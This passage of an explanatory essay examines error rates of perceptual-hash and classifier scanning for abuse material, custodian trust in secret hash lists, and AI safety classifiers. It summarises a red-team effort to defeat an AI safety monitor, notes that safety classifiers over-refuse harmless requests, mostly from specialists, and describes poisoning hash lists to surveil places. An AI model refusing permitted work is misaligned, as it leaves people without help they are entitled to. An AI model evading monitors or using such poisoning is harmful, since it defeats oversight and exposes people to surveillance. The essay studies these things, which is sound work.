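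In 2021, Ygvar had noticed another source of missed matches. The same picture can get a slightly different fingerprint on a different device, because small rounding errors add up across more than 200 layers of calculation. Rescorla considered this a minor problem, which Apple could solve by making the results consistent or by listing every variant. Listing the variants would give innocent photographs more entries to collide with.

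### PhotoDNA and the choice of distance

PhotoDNA matters more than NeuralHash because companies actually scan with it. Its fingerprint has 1,152 bits, and the fingerprints of two copies of one picture are seldom identical. The program therefore treats each fingerprint as a list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists. If the fingerprints were only (10, 20) and (13, 24), the numbers would differ by 3 and 4, and the distance would be the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. Two pictures match if the distance between their fingerprints is below a limit the operator chooses.

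Microsoft has not disclosed its limit or even confirmed that it measures distance this way. Earlier researchers recommended a limit between 150 and 175, and reported that this range produced no false matches and caught more than 99 percent of true ones. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both ends of that range on the unblurred celebrity faces.

| Distance limit | False matches | True matches missed | Equivalent length of an ideal hash |
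| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1 | 24.1% | 34.2 bits |
| 175 | 32 | 17.8% | 29.2 bits |

Raising the limit from 150 to 175 recovered about 6 percent of the true matches and produced 32 times as many false ones. Neither setting came close to the results the earlier researchers had reported. Neither PhotoDNA nor NeuralHash made false matches among the pictures without people.

Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran it from leaked code, but they write that their results are accurate for the version now in use. The single false match at 150 is too little evidence for a precise rate, because another set of the same size might easily have produced none, or four.

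### Where "one in 50 billion" came from

These results are hard to compare with the error rate that PhotoDNA's supporters usually quote. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) put the rate of false positives at "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to Farid's *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), written testimony for a US House committee, and found no explanation there of how he arrived at it.

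The same number had been a target in 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up requirements for a detection program. One was that it should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. On Fairbrother's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), the host said the requirements had been "set up to fail". Farid agreed that any one of them would have been impossible to meet in 2008 and still was in 2021, at least for a program that had to recognise abuse in pictures nobody had seen before. A few minutes later he gave roughly one in 50 billion as PhotoDNA's actual ability to tell pictures apart.

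The figure's match with the design goal doesn't prove it wrong, because engineers sometimes meet their goals. But nobody has published a test that supports the figure or explained what is being counted. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, makes the same criticism of a rival industry figure, one false positive in a trillion, which also has no published method.

How the results compare with the claim depends heavily on what the figure counts. It could mean one false match in 50 billion pairs of pictures. The result for faces at a limit of 150, one in about 20 billion pairs, would then be roughly consistent with the claim, because a rate based on a single false match is imprecise. At 175, the rate is one in about 640 million pairs, nearly 80 times the claimed rate.

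The wording of the 2008 requirement suggests a much stricter standard of one mistake in 50 billion pictures when the program compares each picture with the whole list. With a million listed faces and a limit of 150, the measured rate would give one false match in about 20,000 face photographs. PhotoDNA would then miss the target by a factor of more than two million. Legislators who read the Commission's sentence could not know which meaning was intended.

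### The threshold of thirty, recalculated for faces

The false-positive rates that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report rise with the size of the image set, because each picture has more others to collide with. For unblurred faces, they give NeuralHash a rate of about 0.01 percent, meaning that 24 of the 202,599 photographs collided with another in the set. They estimate that the rate would be 0.06 percent in a set of a million faces and 5.46 percent in a set of 100 million.

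Most of the collisions in the last figure would be between two innocent pictures, so the figure doesn't mean that Apple would have flagged one photograph in twenty. Apple's rate was the number of false matches per photograph against a list of fixed length, so it doesn't rise when more people upload photographs.

For unblurred faces, the false-match rate per pair of images is 2<sup>−30.7</sup>, or one in 1.7 billion. Multiplying this rate by the length of the list gives the chance that one photograph falsely matches something on the list. Multiplying again by the number of photographs in a library gives the expected number of false matches.

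The table below illustrates that sum and is not a forecast. It assumes a list of a million pictures and a library, both made up entirely of faces like those in CelebA. Like Apple's own calculation, it also assumes that false matches are independent.

| Face photographs in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 in 1.2 trillion |
| 25,000 | 14 | 1 in 5,000 |
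| 50,000 | 29 | 43 in 100 |

Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise holds here only for libraries of up to about 10,000 photographs, compared with about 5.8 million at the error rate Apple assumed. A longer list of fingerprints would lower that limit further. Wilde reports that NCMEC alone has shared over nine million fingerprints with companies and partner organisations, though Apple's two-jurisdiction rule would have made its list shorter than its suppliers' lists. If the list held nine million faces, a library of about 5,800 face photographs would average thirty false matches.

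Apple's own test is the best reason not to take these numbers literally. If every picture had been a face like those in CelebA, comparing 100 million photographs with a million listed ones would have produced about 57,000 false matches, but Apple found three. Even if only one in a hundred of its test photographs and one in ten of the listed pictures had been like these faces, it should have found nearly 60. Apple's photographs must have included few close portraits, or the list must have been short or contained few portrait-like pictures.

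The average iPhone owner was therefore probably in little danger. The risk to a school photographer with 50,000 portraits is harder to judge. It depends on how many of the listed pictures have NeuralHash fingerprints like those of portraits, and only someone with access to the list could find that out.

Apple had said it might change the threshold after further testing. To restore the one-in-a-trillion promise for 50,000 face photographs under the assumptions above, it would have had to raise the threshold from 30 to about 75. The scanner would then have missed anyone with fewer than 75 detectable abuse pictures.

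### How much the later checks would repair

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that large-scale use of NeuralHash would probably flag many innocent users. Their data support this for a system that acts on a single match. But they tested only the hash, and they acknowledge that Apple's threshold and later checks could greatly reduce the number of errors.

A second hash would remove almost all accidental matches if its errors were independent of the first's. The experiments with PhotoDNA give some reason to doubt that they would be. PhotoDNA uses conventional image processing and NeuralHash uses a neural network, yet both produced false matches among faces, and neither did among pictures without people. Two portraits with the same pose, lighting and background might well match falsely under both. Apple could have shown whether its two hashes erred independently by publishing how often they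 failed on the same pairs, as Rescorla suggested, without revealing how the second one worked.

Human review is more dependable for this mistake, because anyone can see that thirty ordinary portraits are not abuse images. Under Apple's plan, the owner would have lost some privacy but kept the account. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that people may fare worse under systems that suspend an account first and hear the appeal later. Someone wrongly suspended can lose access to their files for a long time, even if the company eventually restores the account.

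Another reasonable objection is that the test pictures may not be representative. CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, more than 70 percent of them white, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that it probably doesn't reflect the variety of real abuse material. They asked organisations that hold such material for help with a better test, but had received no positive response when they submitted their work. Outsiders can't do much about this while the real lists remain closed to them, and the organisations that could run the decisive test are mostly the ones that supply or use the lists.

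Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12 percent after appeals for 2024, which they consider in line with their own estimates for PhotoDNA. The agreement means little, because the two rates measure different things. Theirs is the share of pictures in a set that collide with one another. A rate based on appeals would normally be a share of the pictures Meta had acted against, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested. If so, Meta's figure is modestly reassuring about the whole process, with roughly one known mistake in 800 decisions, but it is weak evidence of how often the fingerprints alone are wrong.

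The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which supplies fingerprints of abuse images, answered an earlier letter from critical academics by pointing out that virus scanners also use imprecise matching. That is true, and it shows that a tool can be useful without being exact. But the acceptable error rate is lower for client-side scanning, because a false alarm can expose private photographs to a stranger or start a criminal inquiry, while a virus scanner's false alarm usually means losing an attachment.

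By 1 December 2026, with EU governments about to discuss scanning again that month, 594 scientists and researchers had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They write that all widely deployed perceptual hashes are "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", and the experiments on faces support this for the two best-known programs. They also warn that attackers could generate false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users. Engineering that many matches looks technically possible, but how many would become accusations depends on whether the operator has someone look at the pictures before it acts. The signatories don't estimate how many would get past a reviewer.

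## When a monitor judges meaning instead of matching a known item

False fingerprint matches are at least easy to recognise. A match is supposed to mean that one picture is a copy of another, so anyone who has both can check by looking.

Much of what people want monitors to find doesn't match any known item. Examples include new abuse pictures, grooming (in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them), and requests to a chatbot for help with a poison. Finding these requires classifiers, and most AI safety monitors are classifiers of some kind.

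### Checking one judgment against another

Abelson and colleagues describe how the server routine changes when a company uses a classifier. The company chooses a type of model and a training method, and the curator, such as NCMEC, trains the model on its collection of abuse material and on harmless pictures. The company then runs the trained model on whatever its customers send. Such a model is usually the best way to filter video and text.

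They conclude that matching and classifying have very similar security properties, because both need readable content, both depend on a collection that a third party may control, and both raise false alarms. That is a fair conclusion about security, but the two methods differ greatly in how anyone can check whether an alarm was right.

Suppose three reviewers read a conversation in which somebody asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Two think the person is worried about an accident, and the third suspects bad intent. There is no known item to compare the conversation with, so the operator will probably record the majority view and test the classifier against it. An accuracy of 95 percent then means that the classifier agrees with its reviewers 95 percent of the time. If the reviewers share a prejudice, the test will score the classifier as correct when it repeats that prejudice.

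User reports help correct some of a spam filter's mistakes. Abelson and colleagues point out that millions of people click a "report spam" button every day, which gives the filter's builders a constant supply of corrections from the people who know best whether they wanted a message. A company looking for dangerous conversations gets nothing comparable. People planning harm won't report themselves, and a student whose harmless question was blocked may just rephrase it or give up.

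### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of those conversations are dangerous. A classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are right.

By Bayes' theorem, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous (the base rate), *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the example, *p* is 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than *f*, so even a classifier that caught every dangerous conversation would raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

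A second check that examines only flagged conversations can remove nearly all the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first, it passes about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. About 90 percent of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the system misses ten dangerous conversations a day instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If some harmless conversations are certain to fool both, most of the benefit can disappear.

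| System | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, but catching every dangerous conversation | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| The same, but wrongly flagging only 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| With a second check whose errors are independent | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| With a second check that repeats 1% of the false alarms | 90 | 110 | 45% |
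| With a second check that repeats 10% of the false alarms | 90 | 1,009 | 8% |

If two checks share a blind spot that covers one false alarm in a hundred, the share of alarms that are right falls by half. Two classifiers trained on the same examples could easily share a larger blind spot, and so could a classifier and a reviewer who follow the same written rules.

The missed conversations are harder still to count. The classifier alone misses five dangerous conversations a day, among almost 10 million that it does not flag. Reviewers picking unflagged conversations at random would have to read about two million to expect to find one dangerous one. No company can do that, and its users would object if it tried. A real operator would therefore have to guess the number of dangerous conversations, which this example sets at 100.

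### The photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times calls Mark, noticed that his toddler had a painful genital swelling and photographed it to track its progress. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment the next morning. Google's automated detection flagged him, the Times reported in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

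The pictures were new, so no reference list could have contained them. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), human review at Google also failed, and employees looked through all of Mark's photographs of family and friends. San Francisco police quickly cleared him, and Houston police cleared another father whom Google had wrongly accused.

Mark appealed to Google with a document showing that the police had found "no crime committed". Google would not hear the appeal or restore his account. When EFF wrote about the case, Google had still not reversed its decision, even after the New York Times asked about it, and it would not help him recover his data.

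Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show how a second check can repeat the error of the first. These pictures were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but her request did not appear in the pictures. Neither a classifier nor an employee could have learned of it from the pictures alone, however carefully the employee looked. The police were a much more independent check because they could find out why Mark had taken the photographs. Mark offered Google the same information in his appeal, which Google rejected.

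Kamara and colleagues argue that appeals are essential to moderation, since even very accurate systems will make thousands or millions of wrong decisions at the scale of a large platform. They cite Facebook, which removed 4.8 billion items in the second and third quarters of 2019. Users appealed against fewer than 1 percent of the removals, and Facebook restored 10.1 million items, so at least a fifth of the appeals succeeded. If every uncontested removal was correct, only about 0.2 percent of removals were wrong, but many people with a good case may not have appealed.

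### What the police and the Commission count

About half of the reports that reach the German police concern nothing criminal under German law. In 2024, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports and judged 106,353 of them criminally relevant, according to the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48 percent, were not. Meister (2026) reports in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that in June 2026 the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, slightly more than half of them criminally relevant.

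The 48 percent figure doesn't measure how often classifiers are wrong, though critics often call it an error rate. Fingerprint matches also contribute to it. And Kamara and colleagues note that the legal definition of CSAM varies between countries, so an American company can correctly report something that is not a crime in Germany. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, calls the reports in that 48 percent false and says they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. They intrude on privacy whatever their cause, because BKA staff have to look through them to sort them.

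A relevant report doesn't always lead to further action, either. The BKA's president said that the 2024 reports resulted in about 16,000 referrals to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. There may be fewer referrals than the 106,353 relevant reports partly because several reports concern one suspect, and partly because some reports contain too little to identify anybody. In September 2026, members of the opposition party AfD asked the government how many of the relevant reports had led to an investigation, a search, a charge or a conviction. In the text of that question, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) complain that parliament largely can't tell how the police measure their own success.

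Even so, when half of all reports are relevant, that is far better than the 1 percent in the example. Some of the difference comes from matching, and some from companies reviewing material before they report it. The German figure covers only what is left after those steps, so we can learn little from it about how many harmless pictures and messages the companies' programs flagged, or how many of those an employee opened.

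The European Commission's reports on voluntary scanning should fill that gap. The Council of the EU's version of the latest report, from November 2025, has sections on the cases companies detected, users' complaints and their outcomes, and error rates. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, writes that the report gives error rates of 13 to 20 percent for detecting grooming or new abuse images, and none for Microsoft, which could not calculate one. He also writes that companies did not use the standard reporting form and that the Commission called the data from member states "fragmented and incomplete".

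The error rate of 13 to 20 percent is almost certainly the share of alarms that were wrong. If it were the share of harmless messages that a program flagged, a service carrying a billion messages a day would raise at least 130 million false alarms daily. As a share of alarms, it is quite a good result for such a hard task, though it still means that strangers read the private messages of many innocent people. It can't be compared with the Commission's "1 in 50 billion" for matching, which is not a share of alarms.

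Breyer adds that the actual error rate is 50 to 75 percent, according to the German police and a former EU commissioner. At least the German police's figure is probably the share of reports that were not criminally relevant. If so, it measures something different from the companies' numbers and doesn't contradict them.

The EU's legal exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026. The BKA had predicted a drastic fall in reports, but by June the numbers were only slightly lower, and it could find no concrete connection to the lapse. This is weak evidence that scanning is unnecessary, because Meister also reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would keep scanning under other legal provisions. In July the European Parliament approved an extension. Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026) explains that platforms may again look for known images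 and videos, and may also analyse text for signs that someone intends to abuse a child. End-to-end encrypted chats are exempt. Parliament thus renewed permission to judge the meaning of text as well as to match known material, although the published evidence on how well such judging works is much thinner.

### How often AI safety classifiers refuse harmless requests

AI companies publish a different number, the share of ordinary requests that their classifiers block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. They had a language model generate examples from that list, then used the examples to train classifiers that screen both users'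 requests and the model's answers.

Anthropic invited outsiders to try to defeat a prototype monitor. In an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden test questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant.

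*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic for the successor. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more, which makes the decision. The system also combines classifiers that read the text with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it answers. This makes sense given the arithmetic above, since two classifiers that use different information are less likely to make the same mistakes.

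Nobody had to decide which refusals were mistaken to calculate either rate, but this hardly matters when the dangers are rare. At the newer system's rate of 0.05 percent, it would refuse 5,000 of the example's 10 million conversations a day. At most 100 of those could be dangerous, so at least 98 percent of the refusals would be mistaken. Still, the newer system is a large improvement over the older one, which would refuse 38,000 a day at its rate of 0.38 percent, and most people would never get a mistaken refusal from the newer system.

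### Who gets the false alarms

The average rate of wrong refusals over all traffic can be much lower than the rate for people whose work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations concern biology or chemistry and that all the wrong refusals occur in them. An overall rate of 0.05 percent would then mean a rate of 5 percent in those conversations. A virologist has to ask how viruses spread, and a novelist writing about a poisoner may need the poisoning to be plausible. Both will use many of the same words as somebody dangerous. Companies could publish refusal rates by profession or subject, which would be more informative than one average.

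Waiting for several alarms, as Apple planned to, would make this worse. For a user with 200 conversations a month and the average false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of five or more false alarms in a month is about one in 440,000. A virologist with as many conversations but a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would average ten false alarms a month, and would have at least five in 97 percent of months. People's jobs and interests persist across conversations, so an alarm threshold may mostly pick out specialists.

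False alarms can also be provoked on purpose, with classifiers as with fingerprints.

Defenders of AI classifiers can fairly reply to much of this that blocking an answer does far less harm than reporting a person. In the example, the classifier alone raises about 105 false alarms for each true one. If an alarm only stops an answer, 105 people are briefly annoyed, which is a small harm compared with letting one person get real help with a weapon. If each alarm led to a police report, 105 innocent people would come under suspicion for every dangerous one. Even the version with two independent checks would wrongly report about ten people a day. Whether an error rate is tolerable therefore depends on what the operator does after an alarm.

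The reply is weaker for people who are refused repeatedly. A biologist who has one answer in twenty blocked may switch to another product or stop asking about part of her field, and she usually has nobody to appeal to. The reply also assumes that the operator will only block answers. A company that accepts many false alarms on that basis may later use the same alarms to choose whose conversations its staff read, or whom to report to the police. Those uses would require a far lower error rate than the one it accepted for blocking.

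## Who keeps the secret list

A scanner can flag the wrong person even if its fingerprinting works perfectly, because somebody may have put a harmless picture on the reference list. Phone users therefore depend on the list's custodian. This is custodian trust, which means relying on a body whose work outsiders cannot inspect because the material is illegal or dangerous.

Apple, too, had to trust NCMEC, the list's custodian. Apple wrote that NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may lawfully hold the images. Apple could therefore neither make the fingerprints itself nor verify the ones it received. In its threat model, a document setting out what could go wrong, Apple assumed that harmless pictures might get onto the list because a child-safety organisation had made a mistake or been coerced.

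### Two lists from two countries

Apple's main remedy was to compare lists from organisations under different governments. If an American list contained pictures A, B and C, and a British one contained B, C and D, phones would receive only the fingerprints of B and C. Human review was the second protection. Apple argued that with both, users would not have to trust Apple, any other single organisation, or even several organisations under one government.

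How well this works depends on how the wrong pictures got onto the lists. Suppose two custodians each list 500,000 pictures, 50 of them by mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the same wrong picture will almost never appear on both lists, and the comparison removes nearly all of them. But if the second custodian copied a fifth of the first one's list without rechecking the pictures, about ten of the first custodian's mistakes will be on both lists, and Apple would ship them.

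Custodians do exchange fingerprints. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that does similar work to NCMEC, has made all its PhotoDNA fingerprints available through NCMEC's platform, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*. The IWF says it verified every one, and NCMEC may well keep them separate from its own list. Apple required the two organisations to submit each entry independently. But comparing two lists shows only that both contain a fingerprint, not whether two people in different countries looked at the picture.

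Apple's reviewer would easily catch a copied mistake if the picture were a holiday snapshot, but would find it much harder if the picture showed an adult who looks fifteen. The reviewer would have to judge the same doubtful age as the custodians did, and from a low-resolution copy. Apple's threshold of thirty matches would at least make one wrong entry fairly harmless.

Two allied governments could defeat the comparison by coordinating their lists. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list. The two countries are separate jurisdictions, so accepting their entries would let two allies choose what every iPhone scanned for. If Apple refused, it would have to decide which governments count as independent of each other.

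Apple could have avoided this problem at first by choosing its suppliers carefully. That would have become harder as it added suppliers, because any two of them could work together to get a fingerprint onto the list. Two suppliers form one pair that might collude, five form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Apple could have required three suppliers to agree, but the scanner would then have missed more real abuse pictures. Even the two-supplier rule leaves out pictures that investigators have found in only one country.

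Human review is a more serious obstacle to colluding governments. Apple's reviewers would report only child abuse, not a photograph of a protest, so the governments would also have to tell the reviewers which pictures to look for and force them to file false reports. Apple promised to refuse such requests. Abelson and colleagues doubt that it would always refuse, because it had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Each of those concessions affected customers in only one country, however, while a false entry on Apple's list would have affected customers everywhere.

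Apple's rule works best when a state pressures its own custodian. If the US government forced NCMEC to add a picture, Apple would discard the fingerprint unless a foreign organisation had listed it too. The government would then have to get the picture onto a foreign list, perhaps through an ordinary exchange of fingerprints or by hacking the other custodian. It could also pressure Apple, an American company that would do the comparing and employ the reviewers. Apple planned to address that risk by letting outside auditors check the comparison.

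### The audit of NCMEC's list

The best published evidence about a custodian's accuracy is an audit of NCMEC's list by Concentrix (2024), a company that moderates content for large businesses. Its staff viewed all 538,922 unique pictures and videos on the list and judged whether each met the US federal definition of child pornography. They found that 59, or about one in 9,000, did not.

| What the auditors found | Number |
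| --- | --- |
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime, outside the federal definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Sexual content in which the person might be an adult | 2 |

NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five working days. This is strong evidence against the suspicions that the list was full of ordinary family photographs and that somebody had added thousands of political pictures to it.

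The audit is weaker evidence about borderline cases. Between 16 October and 8 December 2023, nine moderators carried out nearly 1.1 million reviews, covering every item twice. They spent 40 to 65 percent of their working time reviewing. If they worked 40-hour weeks, they had an average of four to six seconds per review, and three-fifths of the items were videos. A few seconds are enough to recognise most abuse or notice a picture of a politician, but probably not to work out whether somebody is seventeen or nineteen.

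The moderators also knew NCMEC's answer, since their task was to agree or disagree with it. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) tested how much seeing earlier verdicts affects agreement between reviewers. Three experts from the Dutch police reviewed 2,031 images and videos, sometimes with access to their colleagues' verdicts. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.893 when the experts could see earlier verdicts and 0.670 when they could not.

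In the Dutch experiment, adding a third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8 percent of cases. This suggests that Concentrix's 99.99 percent agreement is partly a result of how NCMEC set up the audit. It doesn't mean that 8 percent of NCMEC's list is wrong, because the experiment used different material and NCMEC may list only clear cases. We would learn more about the difficult cases from a blind check of a few thousand items mixed with legal pictures.

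The Dutch experts also said they sometimes recognise a picture as part of a known series by its background or a logo, even if the picture itself shows no explicit abuse. A reviewer at Apple might not know the series and could reject a correct match, so human review can lose real cases as well as catch false ones.

### One cartoon, 215 appeals

At Meta, which owns Facebook, a wrong entry survived for a long time even though the material was legal and the company held the originals. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating somebody. A Meta reviewer later added it by mistake to a bank of forbidden images connected with criminal organisations. Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before adding anything to that bank. Meta's matching system removed the user's post in January 2022, sixteen months after it went up.

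The system removed other copies too. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals succeeded, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) by the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions. Each successful appeal restored one post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the system could still remove new copies. When the user whose case reached the board first appealed to Meta, the company upheld the removal for a different reason. It later admitted that both reasons were wrong.

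Meta had a system to alert its engineering team to this sort of mistake. The high number of successful appeals triggered it around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon out of the bank. Apple's plan had a similar weakness. If its reviewers found that a harmless picture had matched, they would "refer the matter to engineering for analysis", but Apple set no deadline for correcting the list.

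The Oversight Board verified how many posts Meta had wrongly removed, but Meta did not allow it to publish the total. Meta also did not measure how accurate its banks were for each kind of forbidden content. It has since begun testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find wrong entries, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. That may help on Facebook, where people can see that a post has disappeared and appeal. But someone whose photograph matched a secret list on a phone would often not know about the match.

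### The Wikipedia page that disappeared

In December 2008 the IWF's blocklist included a Wikipedia page about *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions whose cover showed a naked girl. British internet providers blocked the page. The block also interfered with Wikipedia's defences against vandalism, and people in Britain who had no account could not edit the site.

The IWF reviewed its decision and again concluded that the picture was "potentially in breach" of the Protection of Children Act 1978, as ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008) reports. But its board removed the Wikipedia page from the list on 9 December because the picture was old and widely available. The picture was also on Amazon, as The Register (2008) pointed out. The IWF admitted that its attempt to make indecent images less available "had the opposite effect".

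So the IWF may have been right about the law and still wrong to list the page. An audit like Concentrix's would not find such a mistake, because its reviewers asked only whether each item met a legal definition. Apple's rule might have done better, because Amazon's willingness to show the cover suggests that an American custodian would probably not have listed it. Comparing the lists would then have kept the cover off the list on phones.

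The mistake came to light because a page on one of the world's best-known websites had vanished. A wrong fingerprint on a hidden list doesn't attract attention that way, so custodians need other ways to find mistakes. The Internet Watch Foundation (2022) had a retired High Court judge and three specialists inspect its work. The inspectors were satisfied with it, and found that quality checkers intervened in 8 to 10 percent of decisions, mostly over technical errors. Nobody had ever used the procedure for appealing against a takedown. This may be because there were very few mistakes to appeal against, or because some people didn't know about the procedure and others didn't want to argue over whether a picture was child abuse.

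### Whether NCMEC is part of the government

Apple's threat model treats a custodian and a government that coerces it as separate parties. In the United States, this separation is legally doubtful. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, but not searches that private companies conduct on their own initiative. Defendants have therefore asked the courts to decide whether NCMEC counts as a government entity or agent.

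The leading case is *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind lower federal courts in six states. AOL's filter stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of its four attached pictures matched a known fingerprint. AOL forwarded everything to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and looked at all four pictures. Ackerman argued that this was a warrantless government search.

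The court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity. Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, based the opinion largely on powers that no ordinary charity has. Internet companies must report known child pornography to NCMEC, and when it confirms a report, they must preserve the evidence as though the government had asked. NCMEC may also knowingly receive and examine pictures that other private bodies could face prosecution for having. The federal government supplied as much as 75 percent of its budget. The court also found that NCMEC's analyst had carried out a search by looking at more than AOL's filter had identified.

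The legal privilege that allows NCMEC to keep the list was therefore one of the court's reasons for treating NCMEC as part of the government. The Concentrix audit suggests that politicians don't choose the entries, but the foreign list is still essential to Apple's design because a second American list would offer little protection from the American government.

In *United States of America v. Guy Rosenschein* (2025), the Tenth Circuit declined to treat the companies that scan as government agents too. The chatroom service Chatstep had used PhotoDNA to find illegal uploads. The court decided that Chatstep and Microsoft had acted for their own business reasons, and noted that no law required them to search. That reasoning would be much harder to sustain if Congress required scanning.

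Rosenschein also argued that NCMEC's list unlawfully included fingerprints of pictures of unidentified children. The court did not decide whether this was true, because even a violation would not have entitled him to have the evidence excluded. It also upheld a ruling that the government did not have to hand over NCMEC's reporting system, since he could question witnesses about it. The match in his case led police to about 21,000 illegal images and videos, so there is no sign that the match was mistaken. But the case shows that a defendant can challenge a custodian's list in a criminal court without getting a ruling on what it contains.

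In Britain, Lord Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, reached a similar view of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in 2014. According to the IWF's *Human Rights Audit*, he concluded that it performs public acts although it is a private, industry-funded body, so courts can review its decisions. The IWF welcomed this conclusion. The Open Rights Group complains in *Informal Censorship* that the IWF does not publish the findings of appeals, which makes it harder for others to learn from them.

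### Using the list to watch a place

A list could serve another purpose even if every picture on it passed an audit. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone could add real abuse pictures altered so that their hashes match those of photographs of something else. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) measures how far an attacker could use such entries to watch a chosen place through the photographs visitors take there.

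They built a list of 100,000 fingerprints, using animal photographs in place of illegal material, and assumed an attacker had poisoned 5 percent of it. They then tested Instagram photographs of four tourist sights and video frames from two rooms. The table gives the share of these images that matched the poisoned list.

| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
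| Lennon Wall, Prague | 28% | 38% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |
| First room | 57% | 29% |
| Second room | 85% | 59% |

The twelve results average slightly above 40 percent, compared with about 1 percent for unrelated photographs. The attacker would see a place only when somebody photographed it, and would miss most close portraits. In one test with NeuralHash, the match rate fell from 65 percent to 22 percent when a person filled a quarter of the picture, and to zero when the person filled more than about a third.

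Looser matching detected more altered copies of listed pictures, but it also made the surveillance worse. In most of the tests, matches with pictures of the watched place rose even faster than matches with altered copies. Making NeuralHash strict enough to prevent the surveillance cut its detection of moderately altered copies from about 40 percent to 2 percent.

These figures describe a much looser scanner than Apple's. Hooda and colleagues counted two NeuralHash fingerprints as a match if they differed in no more than nine of their 96 bits, while Apple required all 96 to agree. Their false-match rate of 1 percent is also 10,000 times the rate Apple assumed. At 1 percent, a harmless library of 3,000 photographs would produce about thirty false matches, so Apple's reviewers would have had to look at enormous numbers of innocent accounts. No large company could run a scanner like that for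 long. The claim that catching altered pictures conflicts with preventing surveillance is more convincing than the 40 percent figure.

The experiment also left out the two-jurisdiction rule, which would require the attacker to get the same entries onto two lists. And it assumed that matching photographs would reach the attacker. Human review would be no defence if the attacker were a reviewer or had recruited one, because the attacker would get the photographs through the review.

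The attack is easier to hide than the 5 percent figure may suggest, because it depends on the number of poisoned entries, which was 5,000, rather than their share of the list. That number would be less than 0.06 percent of the nine million fingerprints that NCMEC has shared. An auditor who looked only at the pictures would pass them, because each would appear to show real abuse.

### Who controls the updates

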